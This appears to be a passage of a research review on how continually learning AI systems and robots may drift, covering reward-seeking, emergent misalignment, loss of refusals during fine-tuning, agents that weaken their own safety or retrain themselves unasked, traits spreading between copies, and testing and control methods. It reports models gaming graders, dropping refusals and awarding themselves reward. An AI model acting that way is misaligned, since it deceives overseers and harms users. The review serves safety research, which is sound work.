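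The dispute is mainly about language models. An evolved robot with an evolved learning signal does have the two loops, so Pope's point about direct adjustment does not apply to it. His point about different data still applies, but it is not very reassuring, because if two robots develop different goals from different experiences, their manufacturer has a problem even if this isn't called a failure to generalise.

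The analogy with humans is also more relevant to large general-purpose systems than to the robots described earlier, because a small network that learns to walk has little capacity to form plans about anything else.

### Which traits training selects for

Researchers have begun to replace analogies with measurements. One tool is the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads. Let z be how strongly an individual has the trait and w its fitness. The change in the average trait from one generation to the next is

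Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The first term measures selection and is positive if individuals with the trait tend to be fitter. The second measures changes between parent and offspring. For a language model, the "individuals" can be the answers it might give.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, and five contain a certain phrase. Four of those five are correct, and so are two of the other five. If training multiplies each answer's frequency by its reward, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the phrase's share of the answers rises from 5 in 10 to 4 in 6, even if the phrase does nothing to make answers correct. The equation gives the same result. The average of w × z is 0.4, and the product of the two averages is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Dividing the difference, 0.1, by the average reward, 0.6, gives a rise of 0.17.

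*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to 15 internal features of a model during 20 updates on school mathematics problems. The reward depended only on correct answers. A feature's initial correlation with correct answers indicated the direction in which training pushed it, but the size and course of the change varied. The Price equation holds for any trait as an accounting rule, but using it to forecast also requires the early correlation to last, and 20 updates are a short test of that.

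Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the team tested it on several models and training set-ups. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model.

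A simple calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model can learn either a separate habit for each training environment or a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. The general strategy starts out a thousand times less common than each habit. Training consists of 100 updates, split equally between the environments, and each update makes a successful strategy 10% more common. The general strategy succeeds in all 100 updates, so it grows by a factor of 13,781.

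| Environments | Updates for each habit | Growth of each habit | General strategy relative to each habit at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 13,781 times | 0.001 |
| 2 | 50 | 117 times | 0.12 |
| 4 | 25 | 11 times | 1.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.6 times | 8.6 |

A good general strategy, such as careful reasoning about what the user wants, would spread in the same way if the graders rewarded it.

There is some direct evidence that training can increase reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader favoured one behaviour and its users or developers favoured another. Later versions chose the behaviour the grader favoured more often. Apollo Research reports that the average shift towards that behaviour was 86% in an open model the researchers had trained to exploit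 its rewards, compared with 33% in the original model.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. This was a course project on one model, so it does not overturn the original finding.

A model could also learn to pursue something other than reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, lists models whose goal is to have each action reinforced, or to stay in use whatever their reward. It also notes that rival theories predict that a model will pursue reward, follow a patchwork of habits, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All of these would produce high-scoring behaviour in training, so researchers cannot use a good score to tell them apart.

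### Work that the developer did not choose

A model's goals can change further if it keeps learning after release. Before release, a developer can choose the training tasks and remove those that reward cheating. After release, the model trains on whatever people ask it to do, and its objective becomes success at those tasks. Jobs can change people in a similar way. A lawyer who bills by the hour may become less honest about time, and a salesperson may become more manipulative. Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to do a simulated student's homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. A model that keeps learning from such customers might become more deceptive in other work too.

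Whether a machine that learns comes to pursue the wrong goal depends on how broadly it generalizes from what it learns, and experiments have given mixed results. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 study by Owain Evans and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting that a bored user take expired medicines. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

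In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find. It cheated on many other graded tasks, but it was no worse than the ordinary model on ethical questions unrelated to grading. For example, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, however, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused.

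In laboratory training, unwanted lessons have spread between tasks, sometimes very widely and sometimes within limits. Both experiments used deliberately bad training material, so they don't measure how often ordinary work would have this effect. There are more measurements on the related question of whether further training weakens a model's refusals.

Developers might counter the drift by mixing in a little training on good character, perhaps every day before the updated model is put back into use. They could also limit how far the model may move from the version they tested.

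### Reflection that revises goals

A language model that plans long tasks may also come to reevaluate its goals. The researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematisation" for when an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. A person might begin with many everyday moral rules and end up a utilitarian, who judges every act by its effect on total well-being. The broader value can lead to better conduct, such as more concern for animals, but also to atrocities if someone concludes that all suffering must be ended by any means.

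A model could start to reflect on its goals when two instructions conflict, when it meets a situation its values don't cover, or when it learns something that changes how it understands the world. Developers might also ask it to. A model with lasting memory could save its conclusions and act on them later.

The main objection is that a model can plan how to reach a goal without asking whether it is worthwhile, and that developers can train the model not to question its instructions. The reply is that planning already involves dropping subgoals that are not worthwhile, so a model that plans is likely to have a habit of questioning goals. Nobody knows whether that habit would extend to the model's highest-level goals. No experiment has yet shown a deployed model revising its goals in this way and then pursuing the new ones.

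Experiments in which models set their own rewards come closest to deliberate revision of values, though they do not involve it. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small language model was asked for a number from 0 to 9 after each of its answers, with no criteria, and that number was used as the reward in training. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with one of two wordings for the request, but the resulting models were noticeably different. Some claimed to have feelings, one adopted the manner of a party loyalist, and one learned to announce that its own answer deserved full marks.

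In Ackley and Littman's world, each agent's evaluation network stayed fixed for life, and selection removed agents whose networks were bad. Zhong's model evaluated its own behaviour, so training changed the evaluation along with the behaviour, and there was no outer loop of selection to remove bad evaluators. Zhong calls the work a toy project. Many of the trained models also answered yes to almost any question, which makes their claims about feelings hard to interpret. Even so, the runs show how far a self-set reward can drift. A deployed machine that gained control of its reward could have the same problem, and might give itself the maximum reward.

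### Spread between copies

An unwanted goal is more dangerous if it can pass from one copy of a system to others. This has already happened indirectly, with some chatbots taking on mystical personas and persuading users to post prompts that bring out the same persona in other chats. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. xAI blamed an update that had made the bot too responsive to users' posts. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* treats the episode as a real case of a trait spreading during use.

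Training can also pass traits from one model to another in ways that are hard to see. In a *Nature* study of April 2026, described in Bored Panda's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls, Then Discovered Something Disturbing*, a model instructed to love owls produced lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. This generally worked only if both models had started from the same or closely matched weights. Copies of one product start from the same weights, so traits could spread between them this way if they trained on one another's output.

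Future systems may share a memory or weight updates, which would let traits spread between them more directly. Goals of gaining long-term influence could spread especially well, because an agent with such a goal has a reason to pass it on. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that an ambitious goal might need to arise only once to spread. The three kinds of change could then build on one another. For example, a model might pick up a bad habit at work, turn it into a general aim by reflection, and write that aim into a memory that other copies read.

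This last scenario is conjecture. Redwood Research considers spread during use the most plausible near-term way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developer's aims. It still thinks this is quite unlikely with current models, because they are not reliable or stealthy enough. It examined reports from five companies and found that only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos discussed the danger.

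Faults could spread through a fleet of robots more simply. If a manufacturer trains one shared policy on experience from every customer's robots, a fault learned in one warehouse can reach all the others in the next update, even if spreading it serves no robot's goal.

### Possible benefits

Researchers who worry about these changes also expect some benefits from continual learning. If a model keeps its memories as ordinary text, supervisors can read what it has learned as well as observe what it does. What it chooses to remember may reveal its aims better than its answers do. A model that remembers its past actions could explain them more accurately, provided it is honest. Continual learning might also make AI more useful for safety research.

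Developers could also correct a learning model's mistakes sooner. When a frozen model behaves badly in an unexpected situation, developers often just change its instructions. They could retrain a learning model on that situation within a day or so, which may correct the behavior more reliably. But methods that are good at adding skills may not be as good at correcting goals.

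## What happens to safety training when a model keeps learning?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and act as its developer intends. Further training often weakens this behavior, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In experiments, some remedies prevent most of the weakening, but the main tests cover only one to four rounds of new training. Nearly all the measurements come from language models, and only some of the findings apply to robots.

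### Losing refusals to harmless data

Some companies let customers fine-tune a language model on their own data. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues imitated such a service. They safety-trained LLaMA2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals. The other half were harmless requests that looked suspicious, which discourage needless refusals.

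They then fine-tuned the model on one of three ordinary tasks: solving school maths problems, judging whether film reviews were positive, or writing Python code. They sent it harmful requests from three test sets, and a second model classified its answers as safe or unsafe. After the maths training, 66% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 46.4% after the coding training and 6.2% after the film review training.

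Alssum and colleagues treat this as catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses an old skill (refusing) as it learns a new one (maths), because nothing in the maths data rewards a refusal. They therefore tried six methods from continual-learning research.

| Method | How it protects refusals | Unsafe answers after maths | After film reviews | After code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
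| Dark experience replay | Keeps the model's outputs on stored prompts close to the old ones | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Refresh learning | Trains on stored refusals and repeatedly unlearns unimportant details | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that would harm stored refusals | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Learning without forgetting | Keeps internal signals on the new data close to the old model's | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
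| MagMax | Merges the training stages, keeping the larger change to each weight | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Pulls back the weights that matter most for refusals | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |

Dark experience replay stores a few hundred harmful prompts with the raw output scores that the safe model gave them. Training then minimises

error on the new data + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²,

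where λ sets the strength of the protection. The one-weight network used earlier to explain forgetting shows the effect. Its best weight was 2 for the old task and 5 for the new one, so the total to minimise is (θ − 5)² + λ(θ − 2)². Without protection (λ = 0) the weight moves to 5, and with λ = 4 it stops at 2.6.

A single weight can only be set to a compromise between the tasks, but a language model has enough weights to do both fairly well. With replay, the model's maths score was 22%, compared with 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation resembles the anchored weight decay described earlier but pulls harder on important weights. It was less successful than replay, cutting the coding score from 20.7% to 8.5%.

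Alssum and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into the maths data. When these made up a tenth of the data, the model gave unsafe answers 76.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 2.3% with replay and 2.7% with learning without forgetting. When they made up a fifth, the rate rose to 55.6% with learning without forgetting, but only to 3.5% with replay. Replay needed little storage, since 50 stored prompts worked almost as well as 250. However, the model trained with replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

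These are strong results for replay, but each model learned only one new task after its safety training. LLaMA2-7B is also an old, small model that had only brief safety training here, so a commercial model might lose less of its safety training.

### Four tasks in a row

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a longer series of fine-tuning stages in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned three open models that already had safety training on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. After each stage they sent the model 520 harmful requests.

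The remedy does not require stored refusals. For each training example, the computer calculates the size of the gradient, which shows how strongly that example would change the weights. It first discards examples with unusually high or low error, then trains on the 20% of each batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median.

| Model | Unsafe answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Random selection | Selection by gradient |
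|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The figures are averages over the four stages and three runs, and results varied a good deal from stage to stage. Before any fine-tuning, 2.1% of Qwen2.5's answers and 3.2% of LLaMA's were unsafe. Selection therefore prevented about three-quarters of the rise in unsafe answers in Qwen2.5 and nearly two-thirds in LLaMA. It lowered average task performance by at most 0.1 points in any model and raised it by almost four points in Qwen3. It required 51% more computation.

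The examples with the largest gradients were harmless and ordinary, but most had very short answers, averaging about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas the safety-trained models tend to write at length. Training on these answers pushed the models back towards the way they wrote before safety training. Simply capping the size of each gradient hardly helped, as 31.2% of Qwen2.5's answers were still unsafe, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than the size of the training steps.

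Bach and colleagues also draw on earlier research into "safety basins". When researchers add small random changes to a safety-trained model's weights, its refusals hold up well at first and then collapse abruptly. Suppose a model stays safe until a weight has moved by 1, and each update moves that weight by 0.3. After three updates the weight has moved by 0.9 and the model still passes every test, but the fourth update brings the total to 1.2 and the model fails. Passing after one update would therefore be weak evidence that the model will pass after the next. However, training does not move weights at random, and in some experiments refusals have declined gradually.

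### Narrow training with broad effects

A model that has lost its refusals obeys harmful requests. A model with emergent misalignment, the broad harm that followed narrow training on insecure code, gives harmful answers even to ordinary questions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial examples raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

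*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control from the original 2025 study. When researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code cannot be the whole cause.

One explanation is that the training examples serve as evidence about what kind of author would write them. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the author is malicious, and a malicious author is three times as likely as a careful one to write each piece of insecure code. After five examples the odds are 3⁵ to 99, or 243 to 99, a probability of 71%. If the model then writes as a malicious author would, its answers change on every subject. A careful author is just as likely as a malicious one to write insecure code for a security course, so those examples leave the odds at 1 to 99.

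*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports a related explanation, that the model already contains a harmful persona before the narrow training. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with this persona. Removing the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised them to as much as 45.4%. Editing the weights after training did not remove the misalignment.

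Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three competing explanations: a hidden persona, the intent that the data imply, and properties of the training process. These may overlap, since a model could use an existing persona to represent the apparent intent of the data's author.

The effect also varies between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but none clearly reduced the broad harm while teaching the narrow task equally well.

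Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that scores for identical answers can change substantially with the judge or the threshold, and that the usual test does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It also reports that after some remedies, a model passes standard tests but still misbehaves when a prompt resembles its bad training data. The drop to 0% is therefore strong evidence that the persona matters in that experiment, but weaker evidence that the remedy works in general.

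When the persona researchers spread a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects, broad misalignment increased. This is particularly worrying for a model that learns from many jobs, because its developer could not assume that a few bad examples in each job would be harmless.

### Agents that learn from their own work

In emergent misalignment experiments, researchers deliberately train models on bad data. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead examines agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools, as they improve themselves through ordinary work. It calls any harmful changes that result "misevolution", though most of these agents do not use an evolutionary search.

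Some of the agents changed their own weights. Absolute-Zero, for example, sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts. Every self-trained model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe, even though the problems were not explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual in two models that they followed for 200 training steps. An agent trained to use a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. A round of safety training afterwards helped little, raising the share of safe answers in one Absolute-Zero model from 59.5% to 62.75%.

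Other agents stored lessons in memory without changing their weights. One agent, which used Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on software bugs over three rounds and saved general strategies from its attempts. With these strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Telling it to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

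Memories of past successes can also lead a model to act unsafely. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in which remembered successes suggested the wrong action, and models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often took it. In one case, a medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned good feedback before. Without the memories, none of the models acted unsafely. A warning about the memories cut the average rate of unsafe actions from 71.8% to 51.4%.

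The change can be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then offered refunds far too readily, and its safety score collapsed by the sixtieth conversation. This shows that a single experience can matter, but one simulation with only ten test questions at each check is too little evidence to estimate how often it does.

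The team also let an agent reorganise its own coding workflow. The best version generated three answers and combined them, but this seemingly harmless process tended to favour the most detailed answer even when the request was malicious. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and adding a safety instruction raised it only to 13.1%.

Results on tools are harder to interpret because they show that the agents had poor security habits, but not that they got worse with experience. When agents built a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one, an average of 65.5% of test cases ended unsafely across eight models. The agents also rarely noticed malicious code in outside software. The best refusal rate was 7.28%, which rose to 69% with an explicit instruction to check for danger.

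For agents that change their weights, protecting safety behavior during training looks more promising than repairing it afterwards. Replay kept nearly all refusals in experiments by Alssum and colleagues, while later safety training recovered little in experiments by Shao and colleagues. This comparison is tentative because the models and tests differed.

### Models that train themselves

Language models can also learn how to teach themselves. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe SEAL, a method from MIT with an inner and an outer loop. The outer loop uses reinforcement learning instead of evolution:

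1. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of notes, such as facts that follow from it.
2. For each set, the computer makes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it on the notes.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains to write notes like those that produced the best copy.

The trained copies serve only to score a way of learning, as in the Baldwin effect. Qwen2.5-7B answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passages alone. It reached 39.7% with notes it wrote before the outer loop, 47% with notes it wrote afterwards, and 46.3% with notes from the much larger GPT-4.1.

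The model then learned one passage after another, keeping the changes, and gradually forgot earlier passages. The main experiments measured correct answers, not refusals, and the outer loop rewards only correct answers. Notes that improved those answers while weakening refusals would earn full reward. The design has no protection against this, though the experiment does not show that it happened.

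Later systems give models more control over their own learning. The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* describes an agent that turns each failure into a new rule and updates its weights when its user is away. In a November 2026 experiment, a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised the model's accuracy on maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and that the researchers want a person to approve every self-modified model. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* showed that agents doing routine software maintenance may retrain the model they run on without being asked.

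### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction, and outputs a robot's movements. Many of these models contain a language model, so they could stop refusing harmful requests in the same way a chatbot could. They could also lose the safe ways of moving they had learned.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "safety drift" for cases where an update unintentionally changes behaviour that used to be safe. The update might be fine-tuning on new tasks, learning from human feedback or learning during use. The survey treats drift as a risk and an open problem, but its discussion gives no measurements of how large or common drift is. The evidence for drift in vision-language-action models is therefore much weaker than for language models.

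There are good reasons to expect some drift. Li and colleagues explain that most of these robots learn by copying human demonstrations, in which safety is only implicit. A household robot may have learned to slow down near people because its demonstrators did. If its owner then fine-tunes it to tidy empty rooms quickly, the new data contain no examples of slowing down. The maths data used by Alssum and colleagues likewise contained no refusals.

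Bach and colleagues' finding about short answers may also apply to motor commands, which look even less like a chatbot's usual reply than one-word answers do. Training a language model to produce movements could therefore change its weights a lot and weaken its refusals. None of these studies tested this, and many robots produce movements through a separate part of the network, which might reduce the effect.

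Drift in a robot may be hard to notice. Li and colleagues point out that a robot can avoid every collision and still move too fast in a crowded corridor or block a wheelchair user's path. A developer who counted only completed tasks and collisions would miss a drift toward this behavior.

### Small evolved controllers

The small evolved networks described earlier may have learned limits on force, speed or contact, and further learning can remove these limits. They never refused harmful requests, because a policy that only turns joint angles into motor commands cannot recognise such a request.

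Suppose one number, a, sets how hard a robot pushes with its legs. It walks 4a metres per trial, and its feet hit the floor with an impact of a². If evolution selects for distance minus impact, 4a − a², the best value is a = 2. If the robot learns from distance alone after release, it will raise a to the motors' limit, say 3. It then walks 12 metres instead of 8, but the impact rises from 4 to 9. If the robot kept learning from distance minus impact, a would stay at 2.

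A model can forget its safety training even when its score is accurate, because the score can only correct mistakes that occur. A warehouse robot that has learned to slow down near people might work for months in empty aisles. Every change that helps it there could also alter how it moves near people, and its score would not show the damage until somebody walked in. In Nisioti and colleagues' experiments, small simulated policies often lost old skills when they learned new ones, which supports part of this argument. But the experiments measured task success, not limits on force or contact.

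Other findings about language models apply poorly to evolved controllers. A controller evolved from random weights has no earlier way of writing to return to, and no general concept of a malicious author that could spread bad behaviour from one subject to another. Emergent misalignment is therefore unlikely in such a small network. The percentages measured in language models can't be used to estimate how often a robot would exceed a force limit.

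The risk of losing safety training depends on how the robot learns. The Minitaur is most at risk, because it changes its weights to raise a score and keeps the changes that raise it. A robot with a behaviour map keeps its stored gaits unchanged, although damage can make a gentle gait rough. The simulated runner whose Hebbian weights returned to their old values after a collision would probably keep its old limits too.

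Replay could also work for robots. A robot could store sensor readings from times when it was near people, along with the motor commands it gave, and penalise any update that changed those commands. It could then practise without approaching anyone. But the stored commands may be wrong once the robot has lost a leg, unlike a model's refusals, which are still right after it learns maths. The robot would then need to keep the same limit on speed or force but change the commands it uses to stay within it.

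Evolution is another option, because the outer loop can penalise excessive force both during and after learning. This would favour robots that adapt without exceeding their force limits, at least in the conditions the simulator covers.

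## How can a machine that keeps learning be tested and kept within limits?

Developers can let a machine learn under observation before release, restrict how it changes afterwards, and override actions that would break a safety limit. Observing a machine as it learns is still mostly a proposal. Overrides have worked on real robots, but mainly on ones whose policies had stopped learning.

### How a test result expires

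The results of a release test can become outdated if the machine keeps learning. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users. In testing, it refuses to write malware. After release, users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a good reason, so the assistant learns that giving in makes users happy. Six months later, it may refuse much less often than it did in testing.

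Monitors for a deployed system can also go out of date. Developers tune them on the released version, so Pacchiardi and colleagues expect these monitors to miss new kinds of failure and to raise false alarms about requests the system has since learned to handle.

Testers could repeat the tests as the machine learns, but Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, argues that today's safety tests cost too much to run continually. A model might also adapt to repeated tests. Testers could prevent this by testing a copy and then deleting it, as long as nothing from the test reaches the original.

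Some checks that take less work may still be useful. One is to test whether a machine responds the same way in two situations where it should. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws equally well by day and by night, and a tester can check this even after the laws change. Oxford AIGI suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind a model's refusals survive each update, which might reveal a problem earlier than checking its answers would. But current methods for finding such mechanisms assume the network doesn't change.

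### How many tests are enough?

The earlier calculation of how often test runs miss a dangerous habit can also be reversed to show how high the failure rate could be when tests find no failures. If a developer lets 300 copies of a robot learn for a month each, and none becomes dangerous, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows among 1,000 robots in a month | Robot time needed |
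|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 25 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 250 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 2,500 years |

A realistic simulation can supply most of this time.

Testing every new version is even harder. A thousand robots that each update once a day produce 365,000 versions a year. Testing each version for one hour would keep 42 test stations busy day and night. If the test wrongly failed 1% of good versions, it would raise ten false alarms a day. Giving each version 300 test runs would take about 110 million runs a year.

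### Learning under observation

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system learns instead of every version it turns into. They want to find out which kinds of behaviour a system can develop, and to forecast which of these a particular copy will develop.

For the first aim, they propose sandboxes in which copies of a system learn over many sessions. At regular intervals the testers pause the learning, measure what the system can do and how it tends to behave, and let it continue. A sandbox should meet several requirements:

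- Some experiences follow a script, including hostile ones meant to push the system off course.
- Others come from simulated users and surroundings that react to what the system does.
- The system can also choose some of its own experiences, as it would in use.
- Feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflection.
- Every form of learning that the product uses is switched on, including stored memories.
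- Testers watch for a system that behaves differently because it has detected the test.

The second aim needs a predictive monitor, a model that forecasts a system's behaviour from its current state and its likely next experiences. The sandbox supplies the training data. One training example might pair a robot's state on day 10 and its experiences up to day 20 with its measured behaviour on day 20. The forecasts should be calibrated, so that if the monitor gives each of 100 robots a 10% chance of exceeding a force limit, about ten of them do. The monitor should also raise an alarm when its forecasts become unreliable or when somebody seems to be deliberately steering the system.

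Both tools could fail if tiny differences grow or if the system has stable habits that no sandbox run reveals. Some critics think no general-purpose learning system can avoid these problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues have no experiments to settle the matter, so they cannot show that their method would work on the systems where it is most needed.

They answer other objections more convincingly. Output filters block plainly harmful answers but may detect a new ability too late. Developers already retrain and attack models before release to see what they could become, but these tests don't cover the experiences users will later provide. Retesting after every learning step suits only systems that learn one narrow task.

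### What researchers have built so far

Only parts of this proposal exist. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within a conversation. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes models that read one example of a language model's reasoning and predict, for instance, whether it would give the same answer if run again. These predictors outperformed simple baselines, but they forecast how the language model behaves now, not what it will learn.

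*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tracks self-improving agents through long series of tasks instead of scoring them only at the end. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends running the same test many times to learn how much an agent's behaviour normally varies, so testers can recognise a change outside that range.

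The most detailed evidence on repeated updates to a machine that moves comes from simulated driving. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) took two trained networks that plan a car's path and updated them on seven groups of recorded traffic situations, one group after another. They ran each of four training methods three times per network and compared the results with the original network. The updates took place offline, not in a moving car.

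None of the 24 runs produced a measurably better driver. The main test had only 56 scenarios, too few to detect small gains, but every final network tested on a larger set of 630 scored below its original.

The results depended on the test used. The simpler test compares the planned path with the one a human driver took. A more realistic test lets the network drive in simulation, where each error affects what happens next. For one of the networks, a company that relied on the simpler test would have released updates that made the driving worse. That test rated six of the 12 updated versions better than the original, but all 12 did worse in the simulation.

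The overall pass rate also hid many changes in individual scenarios. In that network's main runs, an update changed the pass or fail result on 26–29% of the scenarios outside the group it trained on, while the overall pass rate moved by at most six percentage points. Some of these changes are ordinary variation, since two runs of the same method disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios.

The other network's results support measuring along the way. Under one method, training on a group of situations named after stationary traffic badly damaged the network's planning. When this group came fourth, the next update largely undid the damage. The final driving score was then close to that of a method that avoided the damage, but the worst error along the way was three times as large (12.6 metres against 4.1). A car using the damaged version before the next update would have been dangerous.

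### Limiting how a machine changes

Restricting the learning makes a machine easier to test, but also takes away some of the benefit of learning.

Developers can cap how much a machine may change from the tested version, and test it again when it reaches the cap. Choosing how to measure that change is difficult. Language models trained with evolution strategies have moved a long way in weight space without losing older skills, while in other experiments a small extra change sharply reduced refusals. Comparing the outputs of the old and new versions is more informative, but only for the situations compared. A cap may also block a necessary change. The robot in the earlier example started with a weight of 2 and needed one close to 0 or 4 to walk, so with a cap of 1 it would fall every day.

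Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest contractive learning rules, under which two copies with the same experiences grow more alike. If each update halves the difference between them, a difference of 1 shrinks to about 0.001 in ten updates. This makes forecasting easier, but each update also halves the effect of every old experience, so the machine can't build much on what it learned long ago.

Another option is to store what the system learns as readable text and leave the weights alone. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can improve this way without constantly changing its underlying model. People can read a harmful note and delete it, whereas Oxford AIGI points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Text suits facts and strategies better than the fine adjustments of a gait. Stored text can also do harm. For example,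 agents that saved strategies from their own work began to refuse fewer harmful requests. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes an automatic check that estimates the risk of each memory before an agent acts on it and neutralises memories whose risk is above a threshold. Developers set the threshold before release, so it could become outdated too.

A developer can also require approval before an update takes effect. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 365,000 updates, the fleet would need about 17 full-time reviewers, and five minutes is hardly enough to judge a neural network. Automatic approval is faster, but its reliability depends on the test, as the driving results show. With either method, a robot that has just lost a leg may have to wait for approval before it can adapt.

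Rollback returns a machine to an earlier version. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose circuit-breakers that pause or undo learning when a monitor detects trouble. Rollback also removes useful learning, and it can't repair a broken object or change what users have got used to. If a fault develops on day 10 and nobody notices until day 40, the developer needs a saved version from before day 10 and a log that shows which saved version is safe. The old version may also work badly if the robot's body has changed since.

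Slower updates leave more time for all these checks. Weekly updates would reduce the 365,000 states to 52,000. However, small changes in the same direction would still add up, and a damaged robot needs to adapt in less than a week.

The number of versions falls much further if the robots don't learn individually. Instead, the manufacturer collects their experience, trains one new policy in simulation, tests it and sends it to the whole fleet. Weekly releases produce only 52 versions a year, so the effort needed to test 365,000 states could give each version about 7,000 times as much testing. But a robot can then no longer adjust to wear in its own joints, and a fault that the simulator misses reaches every robot at once. Releasing each version to a few robots first would limit the damage.

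### Overriding the learner

A runtime safety filter lets the machine learn freely but checks each action before it happens. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common design with three parts:

- A high-performance controller does the work, but nobody has proved it safe.
- A simple safe controller can handle dangerous situations.
- A monitor decides which of the two is in charge.

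*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such designs because tests and proofs done before use cannot account for everything a machine will meet. They suit learning machines particularly well because engineers can verify the monitor and the safe controller once, however the learner's weights change. One filter can therefore cover all 365,000 states. Researchers often call this approach shielding.

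Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −λh,

where λ is a positive constant. The closer the machine is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach it, and at the limit it may go no further.

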